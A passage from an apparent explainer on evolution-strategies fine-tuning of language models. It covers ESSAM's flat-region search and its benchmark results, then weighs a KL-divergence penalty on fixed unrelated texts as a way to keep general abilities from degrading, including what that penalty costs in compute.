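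*ESSAM* searches for regions where the score is flat instead. It was tested on six benchmarks outside its training data, five in mathematics and one in code, and its models had the best average results on five of the six. Those benchmarks are close to the trained task, and a region that is flat for school mathematics could still be steep for general knowledge.

The most direct remedy is to make the score measure other abilities too. A trainer could add some general prompts to every batch, or subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the base model on a fixed set of unrelated texts. The penalty takes fairly little compute because the texts are fixed, so no member has to generate anything for it. With 50 texts and 30 members, it takes 1,500 forward passes per iteration, in addition to the 6,000 answers generated at the Countdown settings. The base model processes the texts only once.

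Such a penalty lowers the scores of members that damage the tested abilities, so ES can move the model back towards restoring them. Latif and colleagues' reward protects helpfulness in this way, since half of their training prompts are harmless requests. The penalty protects only abilities that depend on the same directions as the tested texts. It also adds variation unrelated to the task to the members' scores, which lowers *s* and slows learning.
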